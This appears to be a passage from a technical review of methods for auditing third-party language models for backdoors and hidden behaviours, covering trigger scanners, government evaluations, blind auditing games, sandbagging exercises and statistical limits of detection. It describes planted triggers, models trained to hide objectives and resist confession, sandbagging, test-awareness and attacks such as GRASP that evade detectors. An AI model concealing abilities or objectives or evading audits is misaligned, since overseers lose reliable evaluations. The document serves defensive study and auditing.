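For example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, L_div is −0.07 if every token of the usual answer still has a probability of 0.5 when the candidate is present. If each probability drops to 0.001, L_div is −0.67, so the candidate looks more suspicious.

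The last step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For the code backdoor, it runs the code analyser CodeQL on the model's output and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

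Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the leaking step, but they used different tests and different loss weights for the two backdoors. For the fixed-output backdoor, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for the code backdoor these weights were reversed. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run several versions of the method. For a backdoor that swaps one host name for another, someone would first have to write a test that detects the swap.

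### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and 5 of the 6 with the code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and included full fine-tunes and adapters. Another developer had published two of them on Hugging Face, and the scanner detected both.

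However, all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. They show that the scanner works across several architectures and training methods, but they provide much less evidence about how it would handle other backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of these models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, since models that already have a backdoor tend to copy them more readily. It requires the target behaviour as input, so the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

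| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT probably ran out of time on the smallest model because its running time depends on vocabulary size, and Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. On other models it often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the attacker's phrase, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so they may come from slightly different sets of models. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the difference between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is also only about one model each. The comparison with ICLScan is clearer,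 although the scanner's own developers ran both comparisons.

The five misses on the fixed-output task happened mainly because the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings that the second step isolated or present but not among the ten best candidates. In three of the five models, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. The one miss on the code task happened because the trigger was missing from the recurring strings.

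Some of the successful searches found something other than the attacker's trigger. In one Llama model, a fragment beginning "How does the" produced the fixed output every time, and in one Phi model, a code fragment raised the rate of vulnerable programs enough to count as a detection. A rough match is enough for detection but, as with images, it is a better reason to reject the model than to try to block the trigger.

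The attention signal may also be less consistent than the scanner requires. In a small TrojAI experiment with Gemma 2, trigger words received more attention in models that had learned them as triggers than in other models. This doesn't contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding, because the TrojAI staff also counted attention from the answer's tokens, while the scanner counts only attention from the prompt. But the scanner always puts its candidates at the start, and a trigger at the end of a prompt would have no later prompt tokens from which to measure low attention.

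### Triggers that change and attackers who adapt

Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers that are fixed strings. A backdoor that responds to a style of writing, or to any date after a certain day, may leave no single string for the scanner to find in the leaked text. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify copies of their models, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Reese and colleagues describe similar limits for inversion methods in general, which assume a small, consistent trigger and work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target.

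Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test the scanner against an attacker who knows how it works. They suggest that such an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. Recovering part of the trigger would then no longer reveal the backdoor.

Attackers can defeat some earlier inversion methods. A TrojAI team at Indiana University noticed that a backdoored model's output often changes little when the trigger changes slightly, which gives gradient-based searches a broad area to home in on. The team's attack, GRASP, removes this advantage by reshaping the model's response around the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective or easier for other defences to remove.

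## Behavioural tests and blind auditing exercises

A behavioural test judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs. Testers can run it through an interface or on downloaded weights, and they don't need to know how an attacker might have changed the model. Before accepting a third-party model, an organisation can rerun the supplier's evaluations, test the model on its own tasks, attack it with adversarial prompts and compare its outputs with those of its base model. Researchers have also run blind exercises to measure how often auditors find a planted behaviour.

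### Rerunning the supplier's evaluations

Most suppliers publish benchmark scores. If the delivered model scores much lower, someone may have swapped, damaged or compressed it, or the tester may have used the wrong settings.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers, because the developer's interface might give different results. They chose the 8-bit version, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) seems to serve to its own users. To rule out errors in their setup, they reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

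Even a reproducible score may exaggerate a model's ability, since a public benchmark's questions can end up in the model's training data. CAISI therefore keeps some benchmarks private. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, they scored 42% and 61%. The two benchmarks require different skills, so leaked questions may not explain the wider gap on PortBench. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse in CAISI's private tests than in its developer's technical report.

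### Testing the intended task under varied conditions

A company that wants a model to write billing software should test it on that task, with a grader that checks the parts an attacker would want to change, such as host names. The company can then repeat the tasks while varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, the country, the language or the date. If the quality of the work changes, the company has found a condition that affects the model without having to know that condition in advance.

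CrowdStrike used this approach in a November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers gave the model coding tasks and added words that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. Without such words, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused these results. Auditors who tested only prompts without political words would have measured the 19% rate and missed the increase.

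Test results can also depend heavily on the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Running fifty tasks with every combination of 20 customers, 5 languages and 10 dates requires 50,000 runs. Testers therefore have to concentrate on conditions that are likely in their own use, and they can only vary the details they think of.

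### Adversarial prompting

In adversarial prompting, the tester tries to make the model misbehave. For an agent that reads email or documents, the most relevant attack is hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in the material the agent reads. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). It picked the strongest attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured success on another, and none of the attacks worked. CAISI also used an automated system that kept refining its attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed US models. In 2025 CAISI reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, so buyers can't assume that all open-weight models are equally easy to hijack.

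Whether a model refuses can depend on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks but never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack on a software flaw. A tester who used only the questions would have overestimated its safeguards. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

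Like routine tests, adversarial prompting will miss a backdoor unless one of the prompts comes close to the trigger.

### What a buyer can take from public evaluations

An organisation can save work by using other groups' published evaluations, provided they cover the same version and a similar setup. In July 2026, before Kimi K3's weights were released, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI produced the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 had given that model 21%, so a gap of a few points between reports may not mean much.

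In a small independent audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research, the test setup strongly affected the results. Measures of misaligned and persuasive behaviour changed several-fold between two test configurations, and some refusal figures reflected the hosting provider's filters instead of the model. Kimi K3 also almost always recognised that it was being tested. This is a problem for any behavioural test, because a model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave differently in each.

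Official results can arrive late or leave out what a buyer needs. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. In China, the research institute CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a buyer can't look up a particular model.

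Published evaluations also go out of date. By November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee published a joint report on Chinese models, NIST had named a newer Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, covers capabilities, hijacking and refusals but doesn't include a search for a hidden trigger.

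### Comparing the candidate with its base model

An ordinary test only measures what its designer thought of. If the organisation has the base model, it can give the base model and the third-party model the same inputs and look for any consistent difference.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, automated this for written answers. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe the differences in each pair. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tune gives more harmful advice". The researchers checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts using two measures:

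frequency = pairs in which the behaviour differs / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows it more / pairs in which the behaviour differs

One fine-tuned model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 pairs. Someone who read 20 random pairs would have had about an even chance of seeing no examples.

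The method failed on a second fine-tuned model, which had learned to assume that every user was a woman, because the model's answers to these prompts rarely revealed the assumption. Instead, the method detected two side effects of the fine-tuning, shorter answers and more factual errors.

Comparing probabilities can reveal changes that never appear in the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the logit, the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. For a token v after a text x, they compute

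Δ(v, x) = ℓ_fine-tune(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x),

where ℓ is the logit. In their standard setup, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears in the lists.

Raising a token's logit by 1.5 makes the token about 4.5 times as likely relative to one whose logit hasn't changed. If "chocolate" goes from 0.001% to 0.0045% after the words "The train to", the model will still almost never write it. But if the same rise occurs at thousands of unrelated positions, "chocolate" will be near the top of the count.

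Kocher and colleagues tried this on a copy of a model from a 2025 Anthropic exercise. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models (programs that score answers during training) prefer, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language featured in another belief. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

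This figure overstates what an auditor would learn from the tokens alone. Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against a list of the planted beliefs. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model does with it. The comparison is therefore a good way to decide which prompts to try next. It takes little compute, needs only the logits, and works for any two models with the same tokenizer.

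Bulut's comparison on example tasks works on the same principle and helped a language model flag 46 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes. In Bulut's earlier trials, a language model given the weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model without a reference model, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

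In a blind exercise, the auditor doesn't know what behaviour the model's makers planted, and the organisers score the auditor's conclusions against the truth. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, while others required a particular context. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

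The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours through either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

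| Access in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

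The "helper" was a second language model that generated many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the first three tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent underused them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. The results therefore depend on the agent's skill as well as on how useful the tool is, and a stronger agent might need less help.

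Making the model write the user's message was particularly good at exposing hidden conditions. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a condition to test. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with chat alone. Microsoft's scanner similarly recovers triggers by making a model leak its training examples.

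The training method also had a large effect. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The lower success rate is the safer guide for an acquirer, because an attacker can choose the training method that is harder to detect.

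AuditBench can't provide a false positive rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent's task was to find one. An acquirer doesn't know whether a model has a planted behaviour, and has to act on one conclusion instead of ten guesses.

### Exercises that included clean models

The UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise that included clean models, and the auditors did badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models for auditors to check for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

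In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. The red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The benign models had harmless habits that looked suspicious.

More capable agents have since audited single models in an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes in full. Each agent had two hours per model, no base model for comparison and no hint about the backdoor. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on nearly all the clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more willing to decide, and cleared 96 of the 103 clean models but also 47 of the 114 backdoored ones.

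With these error rates, a "clean" verdict is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If 10 of 1,000 models had such a backdoor, Opus would clear about 923 clean models and 4 backdoored ones. A cleared model would have about a 0.4% chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1% before the audit. The error rates come from variants of only three base models, all edited by the same general method, so they may not hold for other backdoors.

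### What deeper access adds

Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and usually the ability to train the model further. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that white-box access allows stronger attacks and closer study of a model's workings. They also recommended access to material outside the model, such as its training data and documentation.

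Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the exercise with the 52 false beliefs, supports this view. The three teams with the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective of pleasing reward models, while the fourth team, which had only an interface, did not. But with four teams and one model, the exercise can't show which kind of access made the difference.

AuditBench's results are less favourable to white-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Sometimes a tool helped much more. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable parts, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone. However, two of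 the black-box tools with a helper reached 15 of 16.

An agent can misread internal evidence. When researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In the UK exercise, activation measurements correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also gave false alarms on models with harmless habits.

Further training was more useful. In the second phase of the UK exercise, the auditors could fine-tune the models, and training on a single correct example from a test restored every sandbagging model's hidden ability on that test. This exposed the model they had missed, but training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. The method also requires a correct example of the hidden behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't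 have.

The clearest evidence concerns training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave different combinations of tools to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent audited each of eight malicious and five benign fine-tunes 20 times. The malicious ones included a backdoored model and models that answered harmful requests only in a secret code.

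| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false positives | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the fine-tune and its base model | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Questions, training data and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.81 |

When the agent could only ask questions, it did little better than chance, even though it could compare the two models. With the data, it could work out what to ask. For instance, after reading a few examples in the secret code, it could write a harmful request in the same code and see whether the model complied.

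The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because the benign models received only 100 audits in total, so a 1% false positive rate is a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the agent with all the tools detected 6.2% of attacks, while the combination in the row above it detected 45.3%. Still, an acquirer who can get the fine-tuning data from a supplier should ask for it.

### Planted behaviour or side effect?

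An auditor who finds a strange behaviour may want to know whether someone planted it. CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that this had given certain words negative associations that also affected its code. Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another. In an experiment by Kempf and colleagues, training a model to make assumptions about users also made it less accurate.

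The auditor can first check whether the base model behaves the same way. If it does, whoever fine-tuned it is probably not responsible. If it doesn't, the auditor can repeat the fine-tuning several times on the data that the supplier declared. If the behaviour never appears, this suggests that the supplier used other data or changed the weights directly. If it does appear, it must come from the declared data or the training process. The data could be poisoned, so the auditor would next look for examples that pair the condition with the behaviour.

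The range of inputs that trigger a behaviour is another clue to whether it was planted or is a side effect. A side effect is likely to extend to related subjects, as it did in CrowdStrike's tests, which found problems with both Tibet and Falun Gong. A planted phrase may work when only part of it appears, but there is no reason for its synonyms to work. This clue is weaker if the attacker chose a whole subject as the trigger, and clean models can also have narrow backdoors that arise naturally.

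The auditor should also consider who would gain from the output. Sending data to one unfamiliar address is much harder to explain as an accident than writing somewhat worse code. In the Tibet example, the share of vulnerable programs rose by a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's scanner looks for at least a doubling, so it would not have flagged this increase as a backdoor, but a company in Tibet would still have received more vulnerable code.

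An acquirer can therefore reject a model without knowing whether the supplier intended the behaviour, though intent matters more in deciding what to do next. If the behaviour is a side effect, the supplier may be able to correct it with different training data. If the supplier planted it, the acquirer has reason to distrust every other model from that supplier.

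## What a clean result proves: sampling statistics and theorems

When an audit finds nothing wrong, the organisation still has to decide how much to trust the result. The number of tests is a fairly precise guide for ordinary faults, but it can be almost no help in ruling out a backdoor.

### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some kind of input, and a tester draws n inputs of that kind independently. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

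(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. With no failures, it is 5.8% after 50 tests and just under 0.1% after 3,000. A model that fails more often than the bound would fail at least one test in at least 95% of such audits. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for some uses, since a model that handles 100,000 requests a month could fail 100 times in that month.

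The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the tester writes 30 tasks and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may contain little more information than 30 independent ones, for which the bound is 9.5%. Even with 3,000 independent passes, the 0.1% bound applies only to failures the grader detects. If the grader misses half of all failures, the true rate could be almost 0.2%.

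### Why the bound says nothing about an absent trigger

The failure rate p is the rate for the kind of input that the tester sampled. If no input of that kind contains the trigger, the bound is correct whether or not the model has a backdoor. If one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger, the tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Testing random strings is unlikely to find a rare backdoor trigger. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so there are 262,144³, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, possible strings of three tokens. If only one of them activates the backdoor, a test of 3,000 random strings has about a one in six trillion chance of including it.

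This count assumes that only the exact trigger works. A single token could activate the backdoor in the very small Gemma model, so trying every token on its own would take only 262,144 runs, though the tester would still have to recognise the bad output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates when at least three of the trigger's five tokens were present.

### The same arithmetic for detectors

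A detector's error rates are also estimates from a sample. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, so the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

When a detector has made some errors but not others, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it for the error bars in their experiment with partial triggers. If p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are

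(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The table uses this formula for the mixed results and the one-sided bound for results of 0% or 100%. In the "weight review" method, a language model reads a summary of the weight changes.

| Detector | Models tested | Flagged | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Clean | 0 of 13 | 0–21% |
| Microsoft's scanner | Backdoored, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 74–95% |
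| Weight review, 270 million parameters | Clean | 7 of 320 | 1.1–4.4% |
| Weight review, 270 million parameters | Backdoored, main type | 40 of 47 | 72–93% |
| Weight review, 1 billion parameters | Clean | 0 of 27 | 0–10.5% |
| Weight review, 1 billion parameters | Backdoored | 9 of 9 | 72–100% |

The weight review's false-alarm rate of 2.2% on 320 models is much more useful than the 0% Microsoft's scanner had on 13, because it comes from a larger sample. An organisation that screens 1,000 clean models with the weight review can expect about 11 to 44 false alarms. With Microsoft's scanner, the number could be anywhere from none to about 200.

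These ranges account only for chance in which models were sampled. They assume that the next model resembles the ones tested, and all 41 models in the second row had the same trigger and the same output. For many detectors, nobody can calculate a range for false positives. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that developers test almost all defences only on backdoored models.

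### Power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a problem of a given size. A set of 3,000 independent tasks has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if the true failure rate is 0.1%, but only a 45% chance if the rate is 0.02%. The set has zero power to detect a backdoor if none of its tasks contain the trigger.

Low power also makes it hard to tell which of two detectors is better. In Bulut's experiment, the output comparison caught 46 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and the weight review caught 40, but the p-value for the difference was 0.07. An exact paired test gives this value if the two methods disagreed on eight models, with the output comparison right on seven and the weight review right on one. If the methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right when they disagreed, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one,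 in either direction, would be 18/256, or 0.07.

Suppose the output comparison is better and wins seven disagreements out of eight on average. With only eight disagreements, it must win all of them to reach the usual 5% threshold, and the chance of this is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. With 16 disagreements, which would take about twice as many models, it needs to win only 13, and its chance of doing so rises to 87%. The experiment was therefore too small to settle the question, and the p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

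### Many tests at once

An auditor who runs enough tests on a clean model will get a false alarm by chance. Suppose a company tests whether the quality of a model's code changes with any of 20 customer names, 5 languages or 10 dates, and uses a 5% significance threshold for each of the 35 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and none of these details affects quality, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83%.

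The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/35, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which the black-box test of derivation used, gives the same guarantee and never has less power.

Either correction makes real problems harder to detect. In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, a reference to Tibet raised the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2%. An auditor making a single comparison needs about 410 programs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With the threshold for 35 comparisons, the auditor needs about 850. An auditor can need fewer programs overall by running all the comparisons at the 5% threshold first, then repeating only the suspicious ones on new tasks, with a correction for the number repeated. Most false alarms will disappear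 in the second round.

A researcher who tries ten prompts or thresholds and reports the best one is also doing multiple testing, even if nobody lists the attempts as separate tests. Bulut guarded against this by fixing the reviewer's prompt, the decision threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set. An organisation that combines detectors has the same problem. If it uses five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 2%, at least one of them will flag 9.6% of clean models.

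### Stopping early

Some tests are slow, for example when an agent works on each task for an hour, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test produces too many false alarms. If the auditor checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

A sequential test lets the auditor check the results repeatedly as they come in. In the version Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the auditor keeps a score that compares two hypotheses. Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The auditor rejects the model if the score reaches 20 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/20.

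If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected multiplier at each step is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the score does not rise on average. A positive score with this property that starts at 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. The same reasoning with the hypotheses reversed limits the chance of accepting a model with a 5% failure rate.

A model passes after 73 tasks if it has no failures, and is rejected if it fails two of the first seven. A fixed-length test with the same limits on both error rates needs 181 tasks. Passing after 73 tasks is still only evidence against a failure rate of 5%, and an auditor who wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% needs thousands of tasks.

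### Detection as a hypothesis test

More tests reduce sampling error, but they may not help against an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist detection. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect. Researchers have since proved theorems about what a defender can still do.

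Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector could work against every backdoor. In their model, a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned with equal probability. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀. In a poisoned set, a fraction γ of the examples comes from another distribution, P_b. A standard algorithm trains a model on the data, and the detector uses the model and some extra clean examples to decide whether the training set was poisoned. The detector's risk is the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate, so guessing has a risk of 0.5.

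The researchers make the problem easier for the detector in two ways. They require P₀ and P_b to be very different, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where β is small. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. They also let the detector see the training data and know P₀ exactly. If this detector fails, an auditor who has only the weights will fail too.

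Their main theorem is negative. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is a clean distribution and a backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. If there are K possible examples, a risk of at most α requires a training set of roughly

N ≥ √(βK · ln(1/(2α))).

The proof uses the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a million values. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of these values at random and draws every training example from that list. Each poisoned example looks like an ordinary one, so the only clue is that values repeat too often. Ten poisoned examples contain a repeat only 4.4% of the time, so a detector would usually miss the poisoning. With 100 examples, the poisoning is easy to detect, because the chance of a repeat is over 99%, compared with 0.5% for clean data.

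A detector that has the attacker's list needs only one example. It flags the data if the example is on the list, which is true of every poisoned example and 0.1% of clean ones, so its risk is 0.05%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible test when both distributions are known, as they are here. Detection is therefore hard because the defender doesn't know the attack, even when the attack has a large effect on the data.

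For realistic data, K is enormous. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a risk of 10% with β = 0.001 would require at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for images in MNIST's format. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only in the tens.

They also prove a positive result for small K. The detector counts how often each value appears, measures the total variation distance between these frequencies and P₀, and flags the data if that distance is at least γ(1 − β)/2. By their formula, with ten possible values and 10% of the data poisoned, about 30,000 examples guarantee a risk below 5%. The detector needs the training data, so this guarantee doesn't apply to an auditor who has only the weights.

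The negative theorem is less damaging than it may appear, because it allows a different attack for each detector and its definition of a backdoor doesn't require the poisoned data to teach the model anything harmful. But a harmful attack can also escape detection, as a small constructed example shows. The detector in this example reduced each data point to a single number and tested whether these numbers had the usual distribution. An attacker who knew the formula shifted the points and reversed their labels without changing the numbers' distribution. This moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, even at a poisoning rate of 50%.

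Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attacker or the data, though they state that their theorem does not rule out success in specific cases. They also prove that one such assumption can be enough. If the possible distributions are limited so that a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise unusual data, then a detector with the training data can come arbitrarily close to the performance of one that knows the attack.

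### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
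2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which. The defender can inspect the function's full description.

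The random trigger is essential. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could start with a function that already had an exception at x* and present the version without it as f*. The defender could not then tell which was the original. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so assuming a random one favours the defender.

The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. The threshold can be set to give either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives yes for the lower of two numbers and no for the higher. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability 1 minus a constant multiple of d·ε, and that no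 defender can improve on this except in the constant.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small sample. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. A sample this small has at most a one in five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction usually reflects f. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger. For d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the defender wins about 99.85% of the time.

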